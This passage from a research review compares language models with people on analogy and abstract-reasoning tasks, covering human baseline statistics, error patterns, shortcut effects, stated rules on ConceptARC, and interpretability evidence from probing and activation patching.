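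Webb and colleagues entered each answer in their regressions as a separate data point. The matrix analysis accounted for the type of problem and whether a student or GPT-3 had answered, but not for which student. Forty students answered 32 problems each, giving 1,280 answers, but answers from the same student are correlated because some students are better at the problems than others. The published confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which compares people and models on illusions about time, uses a better method. Its statistical model has separate terms for each rater, human or machine, and for each of the 115 templates behind its 6,684 pairs of scenarios.

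### What an average hides

GPT-3 beat the average student on the matrices, but not the student who solved every problem. Scores ranged even more widely, from 13.7 to 100 per cent, in the larger group that Ahn and colleagues tested. The median was 83.6 per cent, above the mean of 80.1, because a few very low scores pulled the mean down. A model that scored 82 per cent would have beaten the mean but done worse than most people in the group.

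*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends that researchers report the percentage of people a system outperforms, using a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This is a sensible baseline for claims about people in general, and the UCLA students, whose average age was 21, are not such a sample. A claim that a model matches mathematicians needs a different baseline, and checking whether a variant is fair doesn't require a representative sample.

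A model has no comparable range. Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 40 problems of each of the 32 types, so it also produced 1,280 answers, but all came from one solver. Lin (2025) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that researchers who treat repeated answers from one model as independent participants inflate their sample size.

Repeated runs reduce the noise in a model's answers if its temperature is above zero. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, and asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third. More repeats can cut the variance in that example by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

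A model's answers can vary more between prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt. Lin describes a test of GPT models on moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. A model's score on one prompt may therefore be a poor estimate of how it would do with another.

Testing many models is not equivalent to testing a sample of people. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared people with 34 models on naming words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced about as many words as people on average, but no model or combination of models reproduced the full range of differences between people.

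### What a baseline must report

Claims that models outperform people have often rested on poorly documented baselines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that there was no real evidence that either language models or people were better on the benchmarks of the time. In the preprint of their GPT-3 study, Webb and colleagues describe the people behind the main verbal-analogy baseline as Mechanical Turk workers in the results section but as UCLA undergraduates in the methods section.

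Studies in which people rate text written by models also often leave out details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of such studies, found that 77 per cent of papers gave the number of raters but only 9 per cent reported statistical metrics. None of the papers used a power analysis to calculate how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size, and neither did Webb and colleagues.

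*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models know about chemistry and biology, includes a checklist for human baselines. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with that standard. The developers reported many of the details inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three reports.

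The list below combines the STREAM checklist and the DeepMind proposal with what the analogy studies show to be necessary. A report on a human baseline should give:

- the claim that the baseline is meant to support, and the population that the claim is about
- the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and whether correct answers earned more
- the rule for excluding people, how many it removed, and the average with and without them
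- the instructions, practice problems, feedback, time limit, number of attempts and tools that people had, with every difference from what the model had
- the exact model version, prompt and temperature, the number of runs, and any other prompts that the researchers tried
- the number of problems, how the researchers chose them, and which ones share a template, a story or a passage
- the spread of individual scores as well as the average, and the percentage of people whom the model outperformed
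- the results for each problem, for people and for the model, so that others can compare them problem by problem
- a margin of error that covers both people and problems, and the reason for the sample size
- if nobody tested people, why not, and what the reader should compare the model's score with instead

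## Errors, stated rules and shortcuts

A model that reasons as people do should have trouble with the problems people find hard and make similar mistakes on them. Changes that don't affect people's accuracy shouldn't affect the model's either. When the model and people both get a problem right, they should have found the same rule. Comparing overall scores doesn't test any of these predictions.

### Which problems are hard

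Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3's accuracy with the students' on each type of problem. The correlation was 0.39 across the 32 types of matrix problem and 0.70 across 41 types of letter-string problem, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Because there are so few types, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.05 to 0.65 for the matrices and 0.50 to 0.83 for the letter strings. The letter-string correlation stayed at 0.60 or above when the researchers reworded the prompt, even though GPT-3's accuracy fell.

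It is hard to tell whether 0.39 is low without knowing how well one group of students would predict another. Each student's results contain some luck, so the results of two groups of students would not correlate perfectly. Splitting the students in half at random and correlating the two halves' results would show how high the figure for GPT-3 could have been.

Greater complexity lowered accuracy for both kinds of solver. The table's odds ratios compare harder matrices with easier ones within each kind, so a smaller ratio means a bigger drop.

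| What made the matrix harder | Students | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in which digits rise or fall | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Each additional different rule | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Matching digits in different positions | 0.52 | 0.06 |

Both the students and GPT-3 do worse when the matching digits don't line up, but the effect is much larger for GPT-3. If a solver got 90 per cent of matrices right with the digits lined up, the students' ratio would lower that to 82 per cent without the alignment, and GPT-3's would lower it to 35 per cent. Pooling strong and weak students pulls their ratio towards 1, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller.

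The fact that language models and people both do worse on complicated problems is weak evidence that they share a process, because nearly any imperfect solver does worse on them. A program that applies each rule correctly nine times out of ten will solve 90 per cent of one-rule problems and 73 per cent of three-rule problems, whatever method it uses. The likelihood ratio for this result is therefore close to 1.

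Hodel and West give another explanation, which is that complicated problems are probably also rarer in the training data, so a model that relied on similar text would do worse on them too. To separate rarity from complexity, researchers need problems that are simple but rare, such as simple letter-string problems in reordered alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell found that on the simplest letter strings, unfamiliar alphabets lowered the models' accuracy but not people's, which fits Hodel and West's explanation.

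Rarity doesn't explain the matrix results so easily. Runs of digits such as 3, 4, 5 are very common in text, yet GPT-3 did worse on matrices that contained them. Part of the reason may be that GPT-3 can't always copy the digits it needs from the matrix. Under the other two basic rules, every digit of the answer already appears there, but a rising sequence can require a new one. GPT-3 also did best with Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet when the answer used only letters from the problem. A better test would use a model with public training data. Researchers could count how often each kind of sequence occurs in that data and check whether complexity still predicts the model's errors among equally common sequences.

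An unusual failure that people and a model share is more informative than a shared tendency to do worse on complex problems. Webb and colleagues found one in the radiation problem. When people read the story of the general along with two irrelevant stories, they were much less likely to think of the converging rays, but a hint to use the earlier stories often helped. GPT-3 failed and recovered in the same way. However, the demonstration used only a few prompts, and GPT-3 had learned about the original experiment, so its training data may have included descriptions of what people do.

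### What the wrong answers look like

Two solvers can find the same problems hard but make different kinds of errors. Lewis and Mitchell classified 184 wrong answers from people and about 160 from each of two models on simple letter-string problems. The table gives the percentage of errors in each category.

| Kind of wrong answer | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a different rule that also fits the example | 38.6 | 5.8 | 22.0 |
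| Follows a rule that doesn't fit the example | 14.7 | 31.0 | 32.7 |
| Resembles the target but follows no visible rule | 34.2 | 55.5 | 42.7 |
| Unrelated to the target | 12.5 | 7.7 | 2.7 |

For the puzzle in which *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, the literal answer *i j k e* belongs in the first row. The answer *i j k l m* belongs in the second row because it adds a letter where the example replaces one. The wrong rules people used were mostly ones that would have been right for another type of problem. GPT-3 and GPT-4 made mistakes that very few people made, such as repeating or reversing the target, or using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. The models' alternative rules were nearly all literal, such as "replace with *e*", while people also came up with more inventive ones.

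Webb and colleagues reached a different result for the version of GPT-4 that could run code. Their 2025 reply reports that 38 per cent of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's. This near match is partly luck, because the model made only about 50 errors, which gives its figure a margin of error of about 13 points. The preprint of the reply gave 46 per cent. The 39 per cent comes from Lewis and Mitchell's participants, who worked with other alphabets. Webb and colleagues had also tested people on the same problems as GPT-4, and those people's errors would have made a better comparison.

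Even an exact match would be weak evidence of a humanlike process here. GPT-4 looked up letters with a Python program, which people don't do. If a puzzle has two defensible answers, any solver that looks for rules will sometimes give the second, whether or not it looks for them as people do.

### The order and wording of the stories

In the story analogies, the order of the two candidate matches, A and B, shouldn't affect the answer. Lewis and Mitchell looked through the data that Webb and colleagues had collected on the "far" stories and found that GPT-4 was right 89 per cent of the time when the correct story came first and 61 per cent when it came second. They then ran their own test with GPT-4 and people:

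| | Correct story first | Correct story second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, data from Webb and colleagues | 16 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| GPT-4, Lewis and Mitchell | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| People, Lewis and Mitchell | 78 per cent | 78 per cent |

In the new test, GPT-4 changed from right to wrong on five stories when the correct answer moved to second place, and never the reverse. If order had no effect, five changes would all go in the same direction one time in 16. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, though the earlier data show a similar tendency. People's equal scores show that they had no common preference for A or B, but individuals may have had preferences that cancelled out in the average.

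Researchers often deal with this problem by averaging scores over every order. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, a study in which models chose among three objects, presented each scenario six times, once per order, and averaged the scores. This keeps the order from favouring one model over another, but it hides how often a model's answer changes with the order. A stricter rule would count an item as solved only if the model is right in every order. Under that rule, GPT-4 would have solved 13 of the 18 stories in Lewis and Mitchell's test, which used two orders, and its score would be 72 per cent instead of 86.

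Lewis and Mitchell also noticed a shortcut in the stories. This is one set in shortened form:

| Source story | Correct match | Wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| A mule finds some pears | A girl finds some records | A girl finds some records |
| He suspects they are rotten | She suspects they are bad | They cost too much |
| He wants some, to find out | She wants to buy them, to find out | She gets over her disappointment |
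| They are too high up | They are too expensive | She decides they are probably boring |
| He is too weak to jump | She can't afford them | She wouldn't play them anyway |
| He is disappointed | She is disappointed | |

Solvers are meant to choose the match by cause and effect. In the correct match, the girl, like the mule, wants something in order to test a suspicion and is disappointed when she can't get it. In the wrong match, she is disappointed first and criticizes the records afterwards. But the correct match also follows the source sentence by sentence, so a solver could pick it by comparing the sentences in order, without considering cause and effect.

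To remove this shortcut, Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories so that their sentences no longer lined up with the source. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70. GPT-4 got five fewer of the 36 questions right. A drop at the same rate as people's would have been about three, so the evidence that paraphrasing hurt GPT-4 more than people depends on two answers. The drop among people is better established, and it suggests that they had also benefited from the matching sentences, unless the rewritten stories were less clear.

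### Models that resemble people in some ways

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, made puzzles that connect words with symbols, and varied them to see what would throw people and models off. This is a basic one:

```
square     =>  C C C
rectangle  =>  c c c
circle     =>  C C
oval       =>  ?
```

A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle, so the answer is *c c*. The researchers tested 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, and seven models. Everyone solved four puzzles in a row and saw the right answer after each, so only the first puzzle was zero-shot with respect to the prompt. On the basic puzzles, the three best models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3, did not score significantly below people.

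An irrelevant extra line, such as one that linked "pillow" to *A P*, lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points for people and for all three models. Reordering the lines lowered the models' accuracy but not people's. The largest difference between people and models came when the words were unrelated, for example "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug". The solver can then ignore the words and complete the pattern of symbols. People did only about 15 points worse than on the basic puzzles, while Claude 3 dropped by about 50 points and GPT-4 by 40 to 60. When GPT-4 saw the symbols without any words, it was right about 90 per cent of the time, as often as people, so it could complete the pattern but did not ignore the useless words. Only 14 people solved the puzzles with unrelated words, so the size of their drop is uncertain.

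GPT-4 made more humanlike errors than Claude 3, but its accuracy was less humanlike. About 24 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers copied a string from the puzzle, compared with 19 per cent of people's and 4 per cent of Claude 3's. Sixty-four per cent of Claude 3's errors fell outside the categories that covered most errors by people and GPT-4. But on a harder version that nobody could reliably solve from the symbols alone, Claude 3 and people were both right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for GPT-4.

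People, unlike the models, also had trouble combining two properties of a word. The symbol depended on one property in some puzzles and on two in others, such as the sex and generation of a family member. People's accuracy fell from about 70 per cent with one property to about 40 per cent with two, while GPT-4's stayed at about 70. GPT-4 was less humanlike here because it solved the puzzles better than people did.

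Musker and colleagues conclude that language models may show one way analogical reasoning could arise from general learning, but probably not the way it works in people. Their evidence supports this better than comparing overall scores would, because trouble with counting or the format can't easily explain why a few unrelated words lower the models' performance so much.

### The rules behind correct answers

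A solver can also get the right answer for the wrong reason, which an analysis of errors would miss. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to state the rule along with each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, but built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". The main models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models from 2025 and received the grids either as images or as text with a digit for each colour.

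On text grids, o3 got 77.1 per cent right, Gemini 66.0 and Claude 60.2. People got 73 per cent in an earlier study, which showed them the puzzles as images. Claude's score rose to 72.5 per cent when the researchers also accepted correct grids in the wrong format, such as those with brackets around the rows, so some of its failures had nothing to do with abstraction.

The researchers sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept that the puzzle was designed around. An unintended rule fits all the examples without using that concept. A wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, where colours are coded as numbers, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. On a row such as 2 5 8, this gives 5, which is also the middle number. On 5 2 8 it still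 gives 5, although the middle number is 2. Other unintended rules relied on which colour had the higher code number, or picked out the bottom shape in a stack by how sparsely it filled its area.

One member of the team classified each rule and a second reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. To check how much this depended on the rater, four people independently classified the same 192 rules. Any two of them agreed on 84.8 per cent on average. Because some of that agreement would occur by chance, the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which was 0.70:

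```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
0.70  ≈ (0.85 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed well enough to detect a large difference between groups, but not to settle every borderline rule. They could often have guessed whether a person or a model had written a rule, because many people mentioned the "Copy" button of the program they used. Any expectation that models take shortcuts could therefore have influenced how the raters judged doubtful cases.

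These are the results for text grids when the models could also run Python. The last four columns show what kind of rule came with the correct grids, in percentages.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
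| People (images) | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. In the run without Python, o3 scored 77.1 per cent, and 31.6 per cent of its correct grids came with such a rule.

The human figure is uncertain because the stated rule was missing, unclear or otherwise impossible to classify for almost a fifth of people's correct grids. If unintended or wrong rules were as common among these grids as among the rest, about 9 per cent of people's correct grids had such rules. If all of these grids had such rules, the share would be 26 per cent, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many of these people had probably found the right rule and described it carelessly, but the true difference could still be a good deal smaller than 20 points. The earlier study also collected no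 rules for people's incorrect grids, so nobody can compare the rules behind people's errors with those behind the models' errors.

People also never saw the digits, so they could not have based rules on them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have used the same shortcuts if given text grids, which nobody has tested. When o3 worked from images, 30 per cent of its correct grids still came with an unintended or wrong rule, so the digits in the prompt can't be the whole explanation. This is only a partial check, because o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers. Digits seem to affect newer models too. In a preliminary test on the related ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by about 14 points when the researchers replaced the digits with symbols.

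With images, accuracy was misleading in the opposite direction. These figures are percentages of all 480 puzzles, again with Python:

| Model | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put a shape slightly out of place. These are failures of perception or drawing. Gemini produced the right grid only 5.8 per cent of the time but recognised the concept far more often.

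An unintended rule is still a product of reasoning. It fits every example, and Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect. Their results are therefore strong evidence against inferring humanlike abstraction from o3's score, but weaker evidence that o3 can't reason about unfamiliar problems. Some unintended rules would transfer worse than others. Claude's "second smallest number" would fail if someone rearranged the row, so a model that often relies on such rules should do much worse on new puzzles about the same concept.

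### Whether a stated rule reveals the process

All of this assumes that the rule a model writes down is the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the rule the model gave with it. On text grids, including incorrect ones, it did in 98 per cent of cases for o3, 94.5 per cent for Gemini and 92 per cent for Claude. The stated rules therefore describe the answers well, but they may not describe how the model reached them. A reasoning model works on the puzzle before it writes its answer, so it could have found the grid another way and then written a rule to fit.

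The stated rules also vary between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54 to 56 per cent of them. Disagreement among raters may account for some of this, but a single stated rule is at best evidence about one attempt, not about a fixed strategy for that puzzle.

Musker and colleagues found a case in which a model's explanations were much worse than its answers. Claude 3 did about as well as people on the basic word-and-symbol puzzles when it answered directly, but its accuracy fell sharply when it was asked to reason step by step. In one puzzle, "square" went with *E K C*, and Claude 3 wrongly explained that the first letter of the string was the first letter of the shape's name. Claude 3 probably didn't use the reasoning it wrote out on request when it solved such puzzles directly. It was also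 told to finish well within 100 words, which may have made the explanations worse.

People's explanations are imperfect evidence too. One student in the same study described the right strategy, comparing dog and puppy with cat and kitten, but got only half the puzzles right. Another got them all right but reported comparing the answers and guessing. On ConceptARC, the 7 per cent figure for people and the 27 per cent figure for o3 depend on the same kind of self-report, so doubts about whether stated rules are faithful apply to both.

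Researchers can test a stated rule by checking whether it predicts the solver's answer on a new grid where the stated rule and the intended one lead to different answers. If Claude really looks for the second smallest number, it should answer 5 when the row is 5 2 8. Researchers could also change the rule in a model's half-finished answer and let the model continue. If the grid then follows the altered rule, the written rule guides the answer, at least when it is written before the grid. If the grid stays the same, the model reached it by other means, and identifying those requires causal tests of the model's internal workings.

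## Evidence from inside the model

Different procedures can produce the same answers, and a model's stated rule doesn't establish which one it used. A claim that a model finds a relation in one situation and applies it to another therefore needs evidence about how the model gets from the question to the answer.

Evidence of reasoning from inside the model would require two findings together. The model should represent a relation in the same way whatever letters, objects or wording express it, and changing that representation should change the answer to match. In a letter-string puzzle, for example, the model should represent "one step forward" similarly in the ordinary alphabet and in a shuffled one. If a researcher swapped that representation for "one step back", the model should give the previous letter.

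In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, the researchers call the first property conceptual invariance and define it as

```
f(t(x)) = f(x)   for every t in T
```

Here *x* is an input that expresses the concept, *T* is a set of changes that preserve its meaning, such as translation into French, and *f(x)* is the network's representation. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, so researchers measure how similar the representations are.

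Such tests require a model's parameters, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's. All the evidence below comes from other models.

### Reading activations with a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer also has many attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. To train one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the activations from one layer, and fit the classifier to predict the labels. They then test it on examples not used in training. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the label, but it doesn't show what that information is or whether the model uses it.

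Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, trained probes to tell whether two stories were analogous. Each source story came with an analogous story and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns. The probes averaged 82.9 per cent accuracy in layers 20 to 30 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that the model separates analogy from similarity of wording, but the result is weaker than it looks, because a probe that detected only shared nouns could also tell the two kinds of pair apart.

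A similar problem affects a comparison of what probes find with what models output when prompted. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) uses Latin sermons by Augustine in which an expert had marked phrases that echo each other. The task was to rank other phrases by how well they matched a given one, with a score of 1 if every true match ranked above every other phrase. A probe on a Llama 3 model with a billion parameters scored 0.93, while the same model scored 0.18 when prompted. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the structure but can't use it on request.

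However, ranking phrases only by their distance from each other in the text scored 0.98, because matching phrases are usually close together. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove this clue, so much of the gap may come from positional information that only the probe had. On a task closer to analogy, matching stories that illustrate the same proverb, the small Llama models scored about 0.35 with either method. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.82 with prompting alone.

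### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
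3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the clean run.

If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", that component matters to the answer. To measure how much, researchers use logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference, *LD*, is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and the normalised effect is

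```
effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)
```

Suppose *LD* is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, so the patch restored half of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change *LD*, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

A large effect shows that the activations influence this answer, but it doesn't show what they represent. The patch might have carried over the landmark, the country or the word "Paris". To find out which, researchers need pairs of prompts that differ only in the property they are testing.

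The results also depend on technical choices. In one experiment by Zhang and Nanda on GPT-2 XL, the largest effects were two to five times as high when they corrupted prompts with random noise as when they replaced words. They recommend replacing words, since noise may put the model into a state that never occurs with real text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends a continuous measure such as the logit difference when searching for important components, because accuracy doesn't reflect partial effects. Patching just one direction within the activations may also change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion.

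Patching shows that a component can change the model's answer. To test whether the component is necessary, researchers remove its output (ablation) and check whether the model still answers correctly.

### Induction heads and function vectors

Early work with these methods found a simple mechanism for continuing patterns, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a text contains "K 7" and later reaches another "K", the head favours "7". According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), Elhage and colleagues identified such heads in a two-layer model in 2021, and in 2022 Olsson and colleagues connected them to learning from examples in the prompt. In this basic form, the mechanism matches literal tokens, so it can't apply a relation to new ones.

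Function vectors come closer to representing a relation. Todd and colleagues found in 2023 that a few attention heads produce a characteristic output when a prompt contains several examples of a task. Researchers can add up these outputs and insert the resulting vector while the model processes another prompt. With the vector for antonyms inserted, the model tends to answer "fast:" with "slow", although the prompt contains no examples.

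### Variables in Llama 3

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of an abstract rule inside a large model. Taylor Webb, first author of the GPT-3 study, was also on the team. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B two complete examples of random words in the pattern ABA or ABB, and a third example to finish. The model finished it correctly 95 per cent of the time.

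The researchers propose that the model solves these problems in three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" mark each word as an A or a B depending on which other word it matches. "Symbolic induction heads" then predict whether an A or a B comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" look up the word with that role in the unfinished example.

Their main patching experiment used pairs of prompts like this one:

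```
ABA:  apple river apple | stone cloud stone | lamp door ?
ABB:  river apple apple | cloud stone stone | door lamp ?
```

The correct answer to both prompts is *lamp*. Their complete examples also end with the same words, *apple* and *stone*, but these words are A's in one prompt and B's in the other. The researchers copied activations at those words from the ABB run into the ABA run. This should shift the model towards *door*, which is wrong for both prompts, if the activations represented the words' roles, and should change nothing if they represented only the words. The model did shift towards *door*, and the effect came from a small set of heads in the expected layers.

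Ablation confirmed that the model depends on these heads. Removing progressively more of them quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing control heads from the same layers did this only when almost none were left. How strongly a head acted as a symbolic induction head correlated highly with its contribution to function vectors (0.82) but hardly at all with how strongly it acted as an ordinary induction head (0.13).

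This is good evidence that Llama 3 uses the relation to solve the problem, and it would be hard to explain by memorised answers. But the representations were not perfectly abstract, because they kept some trace of the particular words. The task also involves only one relation, sameness, and it isn't zero-shot in Brown and colleagues' sense because it includes two worked examples.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) extends the analysis to letter strings in which the last letter moves one step forwards or the first letter moves one step back. The same three stages appeared, and the leading heads in the two later stages were the same as for ABA and ABB. Different heads did the initial abstraction, which makes sense because the model now has to detect succession instead of sameness. But this also means that the part closest to understanding the relation did not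 carry over between the tasks. With two examples, a Gemma model still got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time when that letter moved backwards.

### The same score from different mechanisms

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB problems. To see how a network solved them, they calculated its average activations for each role, swapped one role's average for the other's, and measured the percentage of answers that changed to the one required by the opposite rule. They call this the flip rate.

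With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained on two rules had a flip rate of 5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for networks trained on ten. Li and Webb measured the flip rate when the networks first solved 95 per cent of new problems, so the two groups could not have been told apart by accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on data in which some tokens always had the role A and others always B. When every token had a fixed role, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero, yet accuracy on new problems of the same kind stayed near the maximum. Networks with the small vocabulary then failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles, because they had learned which tokens usually go where instead of the rule. A test with altered problems would have caught this too, but only if someone had thought to reverse the roles.

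A low flip rate shows that this particular swap doesn't work, but the network may still have an abstract representation. The term "symbolic mechanism" also covers several processes, because the networks with high flip rates did not all work the way Llama 3 does. The standard ones had symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule to new tokens by a different method, and networks with no attention heads also reached 100 per cent.

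### Relations that depend on the format

Yang and colleagues changed the words in their problems but kept the layout. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* changed the format as well, to test whether Llama 3.1 represents "antonym" the same way in English, in French and in multiple-choice questions.

The researchers compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts to check whether they were more similar when the prompts shared a concept. For verbal concepts such as antonyms, the best head's similarities correlated at 0.75 with the pattern expected of an invariant representation. They summed the top three heads' outputs to form what they call a concept vector.

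For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16. The model still named the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, with 98 per cent accuracy. Its representations for letter-string problems, for familiar lists and for a task that involved finding the letter after a marker formed separate clusters, with no sign of a shared concept of "next".

Other researchers have found "successor heads" in several models, which map a number or weekday to the next one. This fits the Amsterdam result if these heads work only for sequences learned in training. But the comparison can detect only fairly simple, linear representations, so the model might represent "next" in another form.

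Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ran a larger study, *Causality ≠ Invariance*, of seven verbal concepts in four models. They ranked attention heads by how consistently each represents a concept across formats and, separately, by how much patching it changes the answer. The top 20 heads on the two lists had between zero and four in common, depending on the model, so the heads that represented concepts most consistently were mostly not the ones that most affected the answers.

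In one example, a prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty", which Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate. Adding a concept vector for antonyms, taken from multiple-choice questions, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points. The function vector from the same questions carried over their format along with the concept. Answers in that format begin with a bracket, so adding this vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

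Concept vectors can therefore influence an answer, but only if the concept is already in the prompt. Without examples, they had almost no effect, and function vectors worked much better. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may detect a relation that function vectors then apply, or that they may just be a backup.

The symbolic induction heads in Llama 3 are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, and function vectors depend on format. This limits what we can conclude from the results on ABA and ABB, because the heads may represent a role independently of the words that fill it, but in a way that doesn't carry over to a different layout.

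### Finding a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues also studied analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They kept only problems where the model knew both facts and couldn't get the answer without the first pair. They then inserted activations from these problems into a separate prompt that made the model describe their contents. Information about the individual people and books was present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but information about the relation, "author of", was present much more often when it had.

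To see where the failures came from, Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair with one that had the same relation, taken from a problem the models had solved. This corrected 32 to 38 per cent of the wrong answers. In the remaining cases, copying activations from the second term ("Jane Austen") to the word "as" corrected another 26 to 38 per cent. The models apparently often represented the relation but did not transfer it to later words. The second range is probably too high because it comes from the best of many combinations of layers.

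They contrast this with people, who they say find it hard to discover a relation but fairly easy to apply it afterwards. If that is right, the models fail in a partly nonhuman way. But the contrast relies on an earlier study, and nobody tested people on these problems.

For stories, the researchers measured how often a word in one story and a word in the other were each other's closest match in the model's activations. When the model chose correctly, the source story had more of these matches with the analogous story than with the distractor. Shared nouns can't explain this, because the source story shared more nouns with the distractor. The result resembles the alignment of parts that psychologists describe in human analogy, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not alter the matches to see whether the model's choice changed.

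### ConceptARC-100

The ConceptARC grid puzzles, which Beger and colleagues used to compare stated rules, have been public since 2023. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore built a program that generates new puzzles, and used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 tasks with 100 for each of the 16 original concepts. The program combines a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them, and an action, such as recolouring whatever lies inside a rectangle. Each task has three solved examples and ten test inputs.

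The team reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator identified the intended concept 96.75 per cent of the time. The team then tested eight open reasoning models three times each. The table gives the percentage of test inputs solved, for all 16 concepts and for five of them.

| Model | All | Center | Inside and outside | Same and different | Order | Count |
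|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 36.3 | 40.3 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.4 | 79.9 | 33.8 | 17.7 | 16.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.9 | 61.7 | 31.1 | 11.0 | 9.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.1 | 60.8 | 26.4 | 10.2 | 5.9 | 9.8 |
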